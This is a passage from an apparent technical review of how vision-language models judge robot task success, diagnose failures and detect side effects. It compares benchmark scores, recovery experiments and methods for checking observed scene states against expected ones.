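Several of the fine-tuned models learned to do more than judge whether a task succeeded. ViFailback-8B, for example, also locates and explains failures, but neither ability counts toward a FailBench score.

### Movement is easier to judge than contact

The averages hide large differences between sources. This table covers six of the fourteen.

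| Recordings | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it | Mean of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC's staged failures on real tabletops | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail: picking, placing and pushing | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Guardian's altered household recordings | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Remote-controlled robots using 15 kinds of skill | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
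| Fitting parts on an assembly board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the evidence each verdict needs. The video clearly shows whether an object moved from one bin to another, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on this question, although Gemma scored only 0.67. The evidence for whether a peg is fully seated, or whether the gripper's fingers have closed on something, may occupy a few dozen pixels. No model scored above 0.60 on the assembly board.

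This explanation is plausible but not yet measured. Nobody labelled the 2,197 attempts by the kind of evidence needed to judge them, and the researchers describe the distinction as their interpretation of the errors they looked at. The sources also differ in other ways. Judging the assembly board may require knowledge of its parts, which are small. In 61 of the 67 bin-picking failures, the robot ran out of time, and a bin that is still full is easy to recognise.

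In the errors Navasardyan and colleagues examined, the models usually detected when a robot took the wrong object but missed slipped grasps and objects released in the wrong place. Guardian was also weak at detecting objects left in the wrong state or place.

The same distinction would apply to the side effects in the mug kitchen. A current model could probably recognise a glass on its side, which is a large visible change, if asked about that glass. A tap that isn't quite shut is a smaller change, more like the peg that isn't quite seated.

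### The benefit of the doubt

When the evidence was unclear, Gemma-4-31B-it tended to answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it often identified the right doubt but left it unresolved. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, its reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only at the drawer, but no answer. In a recording from REFLECT, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the apple appeared in no later frame, yet the model described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another case, the gripper appeared to hold some grapes in one camera view, and the model accepted this although two other views showed them still on the table.

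These are selected examples from one model, but the REFLECT recordings provide a rough count. All thirty recordings show failures. Gemini 3 Flash identified 12 of them as failures in the main test and 17 in a later run with different settings. Gemma identified 22, while RoboReward-8B judged all thirty to be successes.

The lean towards success is common but not universal. RoboFAC-7B leans heavily towards failure, and GPT-4o rejected three-quarters of the successful runs in Grislain and colleagues' test. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) measured both tendencies under the same conditions. They used VLMs to judge simulated robot arms as "test oracles", the software-testing term for whatever decides if a program did the right thing. Their 1,032 videos cover four tasks, with equal numbers of successes and failures in each. The percentages below follow from the published precision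 and recall.

| Task | GPT-4.1: successes accepted | GPT-4.1: failures accepted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: successes accepted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 25% | 5% | 73% | 57% |
| Pick up an object | 54% | 16% | 84% | 54% |
| Put an object in a container | 74% | 2% | 65% | 18% |
| Put an object on another | 75% | 3% | 87% | 42% |

GPT-4.1 is stricter than Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the first task, Gemini labeled more than half of the failures as successes, while GPT-4.1 labeled three-quarters of the successes as failures. Four open models did worse in a small trial, labeling every video a success, and Saurabh and colleagues left them out of the main experiment. The failures mislabeled as successes included near misses, motions that only resembled the task, and a case where a robot put a Coca-Cola can in the basket when the instruction was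 for a Pepsi.

A lenient judge would do less harm if its confidence were lower when it was likely to be wrong. To test for this, Saurabh and colleagues recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer. For success verdicts, the average was above 97% for GPT-4.1 and above 99.9% for Gemini on every task. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error never exceeded 0.31, where 1 is perfect, and was below 0.1 in five of eight comparisons. ARMOR uses confidence to choose among its own attempts. These results are a reason to be careful with that method, although they concern different models.

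Longer reasoning isn't a sign of a correct answer either. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Navasardyan and colleagues infer that more reasoning effort doesn't remove the bias. The figures only weakly support this, because hard cases usually produce both more text and more errors, but they do make it unlikely that the model failed by rushing the difficult cases. A proper test would have the model judge the same attempts at several levels of reasoning effort.

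Combining several models, another possible remedy, improved the score only slightly. A majority vote among the three strongest scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. The gain was small even though the models' mistakes overlap surprisingly little, and all three were wrong together on only 134 attempts. On the assembly board, the vote scored 0.55.

### Hiding the rest of the picture

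Cropping to the region that determines the outcome helped most, raising Gemini 3 Flash's mean score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0015). The gains were largest when the camera showed a wide scene and the important object was small. Scores fell on some sources, including bin picking (by 4.5 points) and Guardian's household recordings (by 4).

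The effect of cropping depends on both the model that draws the rectangle and the model that judges the crop. On the simulated source where cropping had added 10.7 points for Gemini, the same rectangles did not improve Gemma's score. Gemma's mean still rose from 0.768 to 0.787 with Gemini's rectangles, but only to 0.775 with its own.

Cropping seems to help mainly by removing the surroundings, not by adding detail. When Navasardyan and colleagues kept the whole frame but blacked out everything outside the rectangle, Gemma scored 0.784, almost as much as with the crop. Enlarging the crop to the original frame size lowered the score to 0.774.

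A side-effect report could use this method by drawing one rectangle per object and judging each in turn. The model would then check the glass as carefully as the mug, but it would have to list every object first, and the computation required would grow with the number of objects in the kitchen.

### A start frame and an end frame

Two of FailBench's sources contain only before-and-after images because Guardian's developers, who created both, released nothing else. UR5-Fail has six images per attempt, a before and an after from each of three cameras. The other source, which consists of altered household recordings from BridgeData V2, has two images per attempt from one camera.

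These two sources were no harder than the videos. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.84 and 0.79 on them, an average of 0.82, compared with 0.76 on the eleven video sources that contain both successes and failures. Across all thirteen models, the average was about 0.64 on these two sources and 0.62 on the video sources.

The middle of a task may still matter. The two sources contain picking, placing and pushing, where the final position usually decides the outcome, while the videos include the assembly board. UR5-Fail also has more camera views than most of the videos. Every failure in the household set is constructed and involves a wrong object, state or placement, so none depends on a brief event halfway through. That set has only 100 attempts, so its scores could be off by about eight points in either direction. A fair comparison would judge the same attempts once from the full video and once from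 two frames, but FailBench doesn't include one.

A test of RoboJev provides better evidence that the "before" image matters. Chen gave this verdict-only judge, which normally receives ten frames, only the final frame from each camera. A final frame can show a mug in a sink, but not whether the robot put it there. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories, RoboJev's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

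### Naming the fault

*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) moves from judging whether a task succeeded to diagnosing why it failed, using 296 multiple-choice questions. The execution failures come from real robots running trained controllers, and experts labelled them with faults such as a misaligned position or a gripper that opened too early. The researchers created the planning failures by altering correct plans, for instance by removing a step, much as REFLECT's developers had done. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

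| | Execution failures | Planning failures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47.3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5 | 19.9 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6 | 72.2 |
| RoboBrain-2.5-4B | 43.7 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 without the images | 11.9 | 32.6 |

The best models match people at judging plans but are far behind them at judging actions. The exception is RoboBrain-2.5-4B, a small model trained for robot work, which comes within four percentage points of people on execution failures. That gap is five or six questions, since the published percentages are consistent with a set of about 150.

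People got fewer than half of the execution questions right, so the questions themselves are part of the difficulty. Many require distinctions that Luo and colleagues say depend on expert knowledge, such as whether the gripper was in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. The columns also differ in more than the type of failure, because the execution failures occurred naturally and the planning failures were constructed. Someone who wants to know what happened in the kitchen wouldn't need the gripper's angle, but they would need to know that the mug fell. These questions don't establish how often a model would get that simpler fact right.

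### The newest models

FailBench's leading model dates from 2025. The most recent scores come from Chen's tests in October 2026, which included several of the strongest models then available. RoboJev and its base model received RoboJev's usual input, while the other models received four frames from one camera. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Model | 268 runs on a robot from RoboJev's training | 459 runs from unfamiliar laboratories |
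|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| JEV-27B-VL, its base model | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 |

Fine-tuning again helped only on the robot used in training, which independently supports FailBench's result. However, the general models were not trained on that robot, and they all scored above 90% on it and below 80% on the others, so the set with the other robots is also harder.

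Comparing the last column with FailBench's 0.77 doesn't show whether a year of progress made a difference. Chen's recordings from unfamiliar laboratories come from a collection that also supplied one of FailBench's sources, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on that source. But FailBench left out clips that showed partial progress, and four still frames are little input for models of this quality. Newer models would probably do better with full video, though how much better is unknown.

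Chen also collected 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had published. The one person who labelled them couldn't tell in 65 cases whether the robot had succeeded. On the other 135, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were right 93% to 94% of the time. This suggests that about a third of ordinary robot videos may not show enough to judge the outcome, whichever model is used.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, its model for reasoning about robots, beat Gemini 3.0 Flash on the company's own success-detection tests, both with one camera and with several. In July, Hansen and Xu (2026) announced its successor in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, emphasising better understanding of video. According to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, the new model can find the moment when something happens, such as a cup becoming full, and sort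 a video into one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained* gives Google's figures as 91.3% accuracy for finding moments, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, and 57.4% for choosing the band.

Neither figure is a success score. A mug balanced on the edge of the sink and a mug inside it could both belong in the top band, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly accepted near misses of this kind in Saurabh and colleagues' test. Finding the exact moment of an event could be more useful for side effects, because it would help connect a fallen glass with the movement that knocked it over, but the user has to name the event first.

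### What counts as a success

All these scores depend on labels that record whether the robot did the task. Some of FailBench's sources had more detailed labels, but converting them to yes or no removed that detail. In one collection, operators had rated each run from 0 to 9, and every rating of 2 or higher became "success". Another had a middle category for "suboptimal" runs, which Navasardyan and colleagues excluded as ambiguous. A run in which the robot put a mug in the sink but broke a glass could therefore have been counted as a success or excluded, depending on the collection.

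The glass example might get a different label in one source, where operators deliberately introduced anomalies into kitchen-style tasks. A run counts as a failure if any frame shows an anomaly, so a completed task with an accident along the way could be labeled a failure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67 on this source and Gemma 0.75. Even here, the models only had to say whether the attempt succeeded, not identify the accident.

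Saurabh and colleagues had models grade the quality of a robot's work as high, medium or low, following rules that human graders had used. GPT-4.1 chose the right grade in 19% to 48% of cases, depending on the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20% to 30%. When the researchers reviewed the errors, they found that the models often overlooked slight collisions and unsteady grasps, and sometimes graded a run by its final state although something had gone wrong in the middle. A side-effect report would need to include these events. A grade of "low" would warn the owner that something was wrong, but the owner couldn't tell from it whether the robot had hesitated or hit a glass.

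Even the narrow label can be wrong. In simulation, it usually comes from a short program called a success checker. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks. A language model compared each instruction with the checker's code, then built situations in which the two might conflict. A separate VLM looked at pictures of the results. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks: 40 let an incomplete attempt pass, and 21 rejected a valid one. One checker passed an attempt to place a computer mouse on a stand while the gripper still held the mouse 21 centimetres above it. Rescoring the same runs with repaired checkers changed up to 9.1% of a controller's verdicts. FailBench's two simulated sources come from other benchmarks but rely on the same kind of program, so some of the models' apparent mistakes there may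 be errors in the labels.

The repairs make each checker match its instruction more closely by adding conditions that the instruction requires and removing every condition that it doesn't mention. This is the right way to measure whether a robot did as it was told. But if a robot told to put a mug in the sink does so and breaks the glass beside it, the run would pass even a perfectly repaired checker, because the instruction doesn't mention the glass.

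## Experiments that feed the explanation back to the robot

Benchmarks such as FailBench compare a model's answer with a label. In other experiments, researchers give the model's explanation to the robot's controller and measure whether the robot then completes the task more often. The controller may be a language model that writes plans or a policy (a trained program that turns camera images into movements). For comparison, the researchers also run the robot without the explanation or with another model's. If the robot does better with the explanation, the explanation contained something the controller could use, though it may still have left out most of what happened.

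### A cup in the coffee machine

Liu and colleagues used RoboFail's 100 simulated failures to test whether explaining a failure helps GPT-4 plan a correction. After GPT-4 explained a failure, they prompted it again for a plan to finish the task from where the robot had stopped. This second prompt contained the original plan, a description of the current scene, the goal and, except in the control, the explanation. Software matched each proposed step to the closest action the simulator could execute, and the correction counted as a success if the final state met the goal condition.

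In one run, the robot couldn't put a mug in a coffee machine because a cup was already there. Given this explanation, GPT-4 planned to move the cup away first. Without it, GPT-4 repeated the original plan, which left the cup in the way.

The table gives percentages for the full system, the control and three reduced versions of REFLECT.

| Explanation in the prompt | Execution failures: explanation correct | Execution failures: correction succeeded | Planning failures: correction succeeded |
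|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 41.9 | 56.1 |
| Full REFLECT | 88.4 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| From subgoal captions only | 76.7 | 51.2 | 75.4 |
| From a summary by a language model | 55.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Without the subgoal check | 46.5 | 60.5 | 64.9 |

The percentages are consistent with the robot correcting 34 of 43 execution failures with explanations and 18 without them, and 46 of 57 planning failures with explanations and 32 without them. These differences are large, so the explanations clearly helped.

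For execution failures, explanations based on subgoal captions were correct more often than those based on the language model's summary, but they led to fewer successful corrections. An explanation from captions alone might mention that the pot was missing from the gripper, but not that the robot had dropped it on the way. A grader could accept that explanation even though it gives a planner little information for correcting the failure.

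Even the version with fewer than half of its explanations correct did better than no explanation. Perhaps a partly wrong explanation still identifies the right object, or perhaps any mention of a fault makes GPT-4 less likely to repeat the old plan. The experiment had no control with a fluent but irrelevant explanation, which would help to distinguish these possibilities. It also ran entirely in simulation, with perfect object recognition. On the real robot, Liu and colleagues tested only the explanations.

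### AHA against GPT-4

Duan and colleagues used AHA-13B to give feedback in three existing systems and compared it with a GPT-4 model in the same role.

| Use | What AHA supplied | Size of the test | Gain in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward design | Reasons why a trained policy failed | 5 tasks, with 1,000 test steps per policy | 22.3 points over GPT-4o |
| Task and motion planning | Reasons why plans failed, and a final check | 3 tasks, 10 trials each | 36.7 points over GPT-4o |
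| Subtask checks | A verdict on each subtask | 4 tasks, 25 episodes each | 5 points over GPT-4V |

In reward design, a language model writes the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training, then revises it using statistics from the training run. AHA supplemented these statistics with its explanations. In task and motion planning, a language model writes a program that generates candidate plans, and a simulator tests up to 100 of them. AHA explained the failures and judged whether a plan that passed the simulator's checks actually achieved the goal.

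The largest gain was 11 more successes in 30 trials, and the smallest was five more in 100 episodes. The subtask check used only AHA's verdict, so its gain doesn't measure the value of an explanation. The three comparisons support the claim that AHA's feedback was more useful than feedback from GPT-4-class models. They don't show how much either kind improved on no feedback, because none of them included a condition without feedback from a VLM.

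### The same facts in a more useful form

Because a simulator can supply accurate feedback, researchers can use one to test the content of a report separately from a VLM's mistakes. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave such reports to a coding agent, an AI model that writes and revises programs, which used them to improve a robot's program for five tasks.

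The programs succeeded on 19% of new test cases when the reports gave only the outcome. Success rose to 30% when the reports added object positions in the room's coordinates, and to 40% when they gave positions relative to other objects. With labels for functional parts, such as the ring of a wrench, it reached 52%. The agent could have calculated one kind of position from the other, so the ten-point gain between them came from how the information was presented rather than from extra information.

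The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the task was to hang up a wrench, an agent that received one report per attempt kept changing the final reach, and its program succeeded only 7% of the time. The robot had erred earlier, by misjudging the position of the wrench's ring. Reports on each skill, such as locating or grasping the wrench, exposed this mistake and raised success to 90%. For packing syringes, however, one report per attempt led to 90% success, compared with 50% for reports on each skill. Chen and colleagues explain that a syringe lying across the container's opening already shows what went wrong. A photograph of the end state might be enough to diagnose that kind of failure, but not the misjudged ring.

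Results also depend on which agent receives the feedback, so a good explanation could easily look useless if the robot can't act on it. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both started at 45%. After two rounds of the same type of feedback, Opus 5 reached 74% and Sonnet 5 only 46%. *RoboRecover* (2026) found a similar gap between robot policies. In one simulated benchmark, the policies that had caused the failures recovered from 15–20% of them, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58–70% of the same situations.

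### FailSafe moves the arm itself

Advice such as "move left" doesn't specify how far. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having a VLM, called FailSafe-VLM, output the corrective movement. FailSafe-VLM works alongside a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Every 10 steps, FailSafe-VLM takes control and checks for a developing failure. If it finds one, it outputs a correction to the gripper's position, angle and opening, then returns control to the VLA.

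To make the training data, a program altered one stage of a successful simulated run by shifting the gripper, turning it or freezing the arm. The program then paired a pose on the faulty path, P_d, with one on the correct path, P_c. The correction is the difference between them:

ΔA = P_c − P_d

The simulator moved the arm to P_d, then to P_c, and continued with the task. A correction entered the dataset only if the task then succeeded. This produced about 131,000 examples from three tasks: picking up, pushing and stacking cubes.

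The test covered the same three tasks in new layouts, with 75 runs per condition.

| VLA | Success alone | Success with FailSafe-VLM | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% | 17 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% | 6 |
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% | 3 |

The headline gain of up to 22.6 points is the three-task average for OpenVLA, by far the weakest of these policies. OpenVLA-OFT also improved by 17.4 points on three tasks with a sphere and a charger, objects absent from FailSafe-VLM's training data.

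Lin and colleagues report that FailSafe-VLM often helped by nudging an arm that was stuck or about to fail. A random nudge might also free a stuck arm, but they did not test one. FailSafe-VLM identified the exact type of failure in 84% of test cases, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, so its corrections probably did not work by luck alone. The recovery method in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) would make a good control, because the arm retraces its recent motion and the unchanged policy tries again without any diagnosis of what went wrong.

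### Retries on real robots

Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian to check each plan and subtask while a robot worked. When Guardian detected a failure, they fed its reasoning back to the planner, and the robot could retry up to three times. The simulated test had 1,000 episodes per condition. On the real robot, each condition had 60 ordinary runs and 60 in which a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one.

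| Checker | Simulated success rate | Ordinary real runs, successes | Disturbed real runs, successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 34 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B without failure training | 0.49 | 28 | 25 |
| Fine-tuned, without written reasoning | 0.51 | 41 | 33 |
| Guardian, with written reasoning | 0.54 | 44 | 38 |

Detecting a failure and trying again, without any written reasoning, raised the successes on disturbed runs from 9 to 33. Adding the reasoning produced five more. Training on reasoning also improved Guardian's verdicts, so those five may not measure how much the explanation helped the planner.

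A poor checker can make a robot fail more often. InternVL3-8B without failure training lowered the number of successes on ordinary runs from 34 to 28, which Pacaud and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in telling success from failure. A false alarm can make a robot repeat a step that had already worked.

Another system, *LERa* (2025), has a VLM look at the scene, explain the problem and then write a new plan. It improved success by more than 40% over its baselines, which included a VLM that replanned in a single step. On a real robot, it succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. The comparison with single-step replanning suggests that explaining the problem first can help even when the model could replan directly from the same image.

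Zeng and colleagues tested ViFailback-8B's corrections, which it draws as symbols, on three real tasks with 21 trials of each. The robot's vision-language-action model succeeded in 32 of the 63 trials on its own. After training to follow the symbols, it succeeded in 46 trials with them and 33 without them, so the extra training data doesn't explain the gain. In a second set-up, a separate motion controller followed the symbols and the robot succeeded in 47 trials, but the controller also used its own grasp-planning model, which may have contributed to the gain. Neither set-up shows how often the robot would have recovered with a second attempt and no diagnosis.

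### Which facts earn credit

In these experiments, the value of an explanation x is the increase in the chance of success:

value(x) = P(success with x) − P(success without x)

Suppose the robot in the mug kitchen drops the mug beside the sink and causes the same four side effects as before. One explanation mentions only the dropped mug, and another also lists the side effects. Either one is enough for a planner to send the arm back for the mug, so they have the same value, although the first has a side-effect recall of 0 and the second a recall of 1. The longer explanation could do worse if the extra details confuse the planner.

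Mentioning the open drawer would improve success only if the drawer blocked the arm. Similarly, the cup in the coffee machine mattered because it was in the way. Mentioning the cup would not have helped the robot finish the task if it had stood beside the machine.

In REFLECT's boiling task, the robot lit the wrong burner. GPT-4's correction plan turned off that empty burner and turned on the one under the pot. But the success check required only a pot of water on a lit burner, so a plan that left the empty burner on would have received the same score.

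*FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to repairing side effects. A VLM judges from videos of failed runs whether the robot can retry or must first reset something. If a reset is needed, the VLM identifies the object, such as a toppled cup, and the time of the error. People then demonstrate the reset from the failed state, and the robot learns it as a separate skill. The robot in the mug kitchen could use a skill like that on the fallen glass. However, *FLARE* calls for a reset only when the task policy can't continue from the changed scene, so a glass that isn't in the way would stay on its side.

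FailSafe's filter has the same limitation because it keeps any correction that leads to success, even if the arm disturbs other objects on the way. The motion planner tested with AHA is stricter and rejects plans with collisions. But the simulator detects those collisions, and reporting them would not improve the VLM's results.

### New disturbances during recovery

Recovery takes extra movement, which can cause more side effects. Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of disturbing something (an invented figure) and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one disturbance after a first attempt and three retries is

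1 − (1 − 0.20)⁴ = 0.59

The task may be more likely to succeed after four attempts, but the robot is also more likely to leave objects in the kitchen out of place. The real risk could be higher, since *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) notes that a failure can leave the gripper in an awkward pose and change its contact with nearby objects.

The published results for REFLECT, AHA, FailSafe, Guardian and ViFailback give success rates but don't count new disturbances during recovery. Other studies offer only partial evidence. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a robot that knocked a bowl out of position while placing cream in it. The monitor didn't trigger a recovery because it detects disagreement between the policy's proposed actions, and these remained consistent. This is one of seven selected failures, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

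*RoboARCade* (2026) tracks the outcome of each retry. When an attempt had failed because of a wrong approach, the next one failed on the wrong object in 1% to 12% of cases, depending on the AI model and its inputs. Some retries therefore introduced a new kind of error, but the figures don't show whether the robot moved the wrong object or left it in place.

*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) comes closest to measuring the burden of disturbances. It recorded how much time people spent helping a robot that practised without automatic resets. When retries were limited to two, people stepped in six times in about 20 minutes of robot time, and only three of those interventions were stops required by the limit. People spent most of their time on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, including 130 seconds on one repair. A cube that the robot pushed aside but could still reach would not have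 added to the recorded time.

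## Comparing the expected state with the observed one

The recovery experiments counted only finished tasks, not other changes to the room. To count those disturbances too, a system needs to compare the observed state with an expected state, meaning how the scene should look if the plan works and nothing else changes. Cameras supply the observed state for the parts of the scene they can see. The expected state must come from another source, which largely determines which side effects the comparison can reveal.

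### Three places to get an expected state

The oldest source of an expected state is a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions using a formal description of each one. The description lists preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which should hold afterwards. For putting a mug in a sink, the precondition might be that the robot is holding the mug, and the effects might be that the mug is in the sink and the gripper is empty. The expected state is the state before the action with those effects applied.

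A robot can also keep its own record of the room, often called a world model, and update it after every action. The expected state then includes objects the camera can't currently see. Alternatively, a VLM can predict the outcome from a picture and the name of the action. This requires neither a programmer nor a database, but the prediction may be wrong.

Planners handle the frame problem by assuming that anything not mentioned in an action's effects stays the same. Nobody has to specify, for example, that a glass stays upright when the robot moves a mug. This works well for planning, but checking only the listed effects won't show whether the glass fell over.

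### A move with seven listed effects

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses VLMs to connect a symbolic planner to images. Software turns each fact into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the VLM answers from the current image. The VLM checks an action's preconditions before the action and its effects afterwards.

One of their two settings is a table of coloured blocks stacked in columns. The only action is to move the top block of one column to the top of another.

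In an invented example, yellow is on red in column 1, purple is in column 2, green is in column 3, and column 4 is empty. The planner moves yellow to column 2. On the way, the arm pushes green into column 4.

| Fact | Before | Expected after | Observed after | Listed as an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow is on red | yes | no | no | yes |
| Red is clear | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow is on purple | no | yes | yes | yes |
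| Purple is clear | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yellow is in column 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yellow is in column 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow is clear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Green is in column 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Green is in column 4 | no | no | yes | no |

All seven listed effects match, so the check passes and the planner continues with green still recorded in column 3. In the terms used for the mug kitchen, the check shows that E − O is empty but does not compute O − E.

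Four blocks and four columns give 32 facts about the blocks: 12 about which block is on which, 16 about columns and 4 about whether a block is clear. The check covers 7 of them. Both facts about green are among the other 25, so detecting the change right after the move requires asking about facts that should have stayed the same.

Merler and colleagues' method has the VLM go through all the facts again only when an answer differs from what the planner expects. This full check is meant to catch unintended consequences of the action, such as a bowl falling over while the robot moves another one. The method would therefore detect green's new position if yellow had also landed in the wrong column. After a successful move, it would do so only if a later action depended on green. REFLECT's subgoal check has a similar gap, since only a "no" leads to further questions about the step.

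Even the full set of questions covers only the facts someone defined. The block world has no fact for whether a block is chipped, and a kitchen described only by "on", "open" and "next to" would have none for whether a glass is lying on its side.

### How small errors add up

Checking every fact after every action would reveal green's move, but it would also multiply the VLM's mistakes. Suppose the VLM answers each question correctly 95% of the time (an invented figure) and the planner's record of the previous state is right. On average, the VLM would detect 1.9 of the two changed facts. It would also report a change in 0.05 × 23 = 1.15 of the unlisted facts that stayed the same, so about 62% of the reported changes would be real. In a room with 200 unlisted facts, two of them changed, the share would be

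1.9 / (1.9 + 0.05 × 198) = 0.16

The kitchen's owner would soon ignore side-effect reports that are wrong five times out of six. High precision on side effects requires very high accuracy for each fact.

In the block setting, the stronger VLMs came close to that accuracy when judging which block was on which, but they were worse at judging whether a block was clear. In the other setting, a simulated home with a mobile robot, even the strongest models stayed below 90% accuracy when judging whether objects were next to each other, open or within reach.

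A household task can require up to 120 such answers, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. If errors were independent and each answer had a 99% chance of being right, all 120 would be right about 30% of the time (0.99¹²⁰). At 90% accuracy, the chance would be about three in a million. These figures overstate the problem because some errors do no harm, but the measured success rates are also very low.

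The full comparison used five open models and 75 tasks in each setting. Merler and colleagues also had the same VLMs choose actions directly, without a symbolic planner. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Setting and role of the VLM | Simple | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, checking facts for a planner | 67 | 47 | 24 | 46 |
| Blocks, choosing actions directly | 22 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
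| Home, checking facts for a planner | 11 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Home, choosing actions directly | 58 | 27 | 18 | 34 |

The 5% comes despite considerable help from the simulator, which supplied the facts that the camera couldn't see. In one case the VLM judged an open window to be closed because the panes were aligned and it found no gap between them. The planner then tried to open the window, which was impossible. An error like this can repeat until the episode ends. The opposite mistake, judging a false condition to be true, is just as damaging. When a VLM wrongly judged that an orange block had something on top of it, the planner ruled out the move it needed and found no other plan. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered did not consistently improve the results.

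The 34% for choosing actions directly isn't evidence of better perception. One of the five models, InternVL3.5-38B, completed 24% of the household tasks with either real or blank images, so it apparently relied on the text it received and on general knowledge of how household tasks go. On the block tasks, blank images cut its success from 16% to 4%.

None of these scores measures how well the full check detects side effects. The simulated home puts objects directly into an end state that the action allows, with some random variation in position, so no moving arm can knock over a bowl.

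### A stored record of the room

If a photograph shows an empty gripper, the robot may have placed the part, dropped it or never picked it up. A record of what the robot was holding a moment earlier helps distinguish these cases. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) builds such a record for factory robots. The record stores the objects' positions, the relations between them, the robot's progress through the task and a label for what the robot is doing, such as "holding the gear".

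Before each action, a VLM outputs a proposed action, claims about the scene and a predicted outcome. Software compares the claims with the stored record. For "A is on B", it checks that A's centre lies over B and that the vertical gap between them is small. If a claim fails the check, the robot doesn't carry out the action.

After a failed action, the software compares the expected outcome with the updated record. It calculates two differences between sets of relations:

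missing = expected − observed

unexpected = observed − expected

The expected set has to include the stored relations that the action should not change, or every undisturbed object would count as unexpected. If the robot drops a mug on the way to the sink, "mug in sink" is missing and "mug on floor" is unexpected. The software also measures how far the objects involved in the action are from their expected positions, and flags differences of more than 5 centimetres. It then looks up the robot's expected and observed activity in a fixed table to name the failure.

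| Expected activity | Observed activity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Holding X | Idle | The grasp slipped or the gripper failed |
| Holding X | Holding Y | The robot took the wrong object |
| Approaching X | Idle | Something interrupted the motion, or the robot collided |
| Placing X on Y | Holding X | The placement didn't work |

The VLM receives this report and plans the recovery.

The list of unexpected relations is the closest thing to a list of side effects in any system covered so far. If a glass fell from the counter while the robot was moving the mug, "glass on floor" would belong on it. But three design choices make the system likely to miss side effects. First, it runs the diagnosis only after a failure, so a successful action produces no list. Second, a VLM uses the task description and a camera image to decide which kinds of object matter to the task, and the software discards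 the pixels of everything else. The paper's example list for fetching a drink is bottle, can, cup and table, so a vase wouldn't be recorded. Third, a glass that tips over without falling is still on the counter, so its relation doesn't change, and the system checks the positions only of objects the action involves.

Tang and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm in 60 assembly runs. In 20 of them, they induced a failure by making a part slip, adding an obstacle or moving the target. The system completed 95% of the runs, but only 37% of its diagnoses were correct, which is consistent with 17 correct diagnoses in 46 attempts. It found the cause on the first attempt in 6 of the 20 failures and after several attempts in another 11. A wrong first diagnosis does little harm if the robot can look again and retry, but an owner who reads the first report would usually be given the wrong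 cause.

The diagnosis figure is uncertain because a second experiment with the full system gave 69%, with no explanation for the difference. That experiment is still more informative. Without the label for the robot's current activity, success fell from 95% to 55% over 20 runs, and no diagnosis was correct. The comparison with other systems is harder to interpret. All of them scored 0%, and if they faced the same mix of runs, they also failed the 40 in which nobody had induced a failure.

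The record is also only as accurate as the perception behind it. Tang and colleagues note that if the software merges two red cubes into one, the record will contain one cube. When the software later detects both, the comparison would show the second cube as an unexpected object, even though it was there from the start.

### Asking for every changed state

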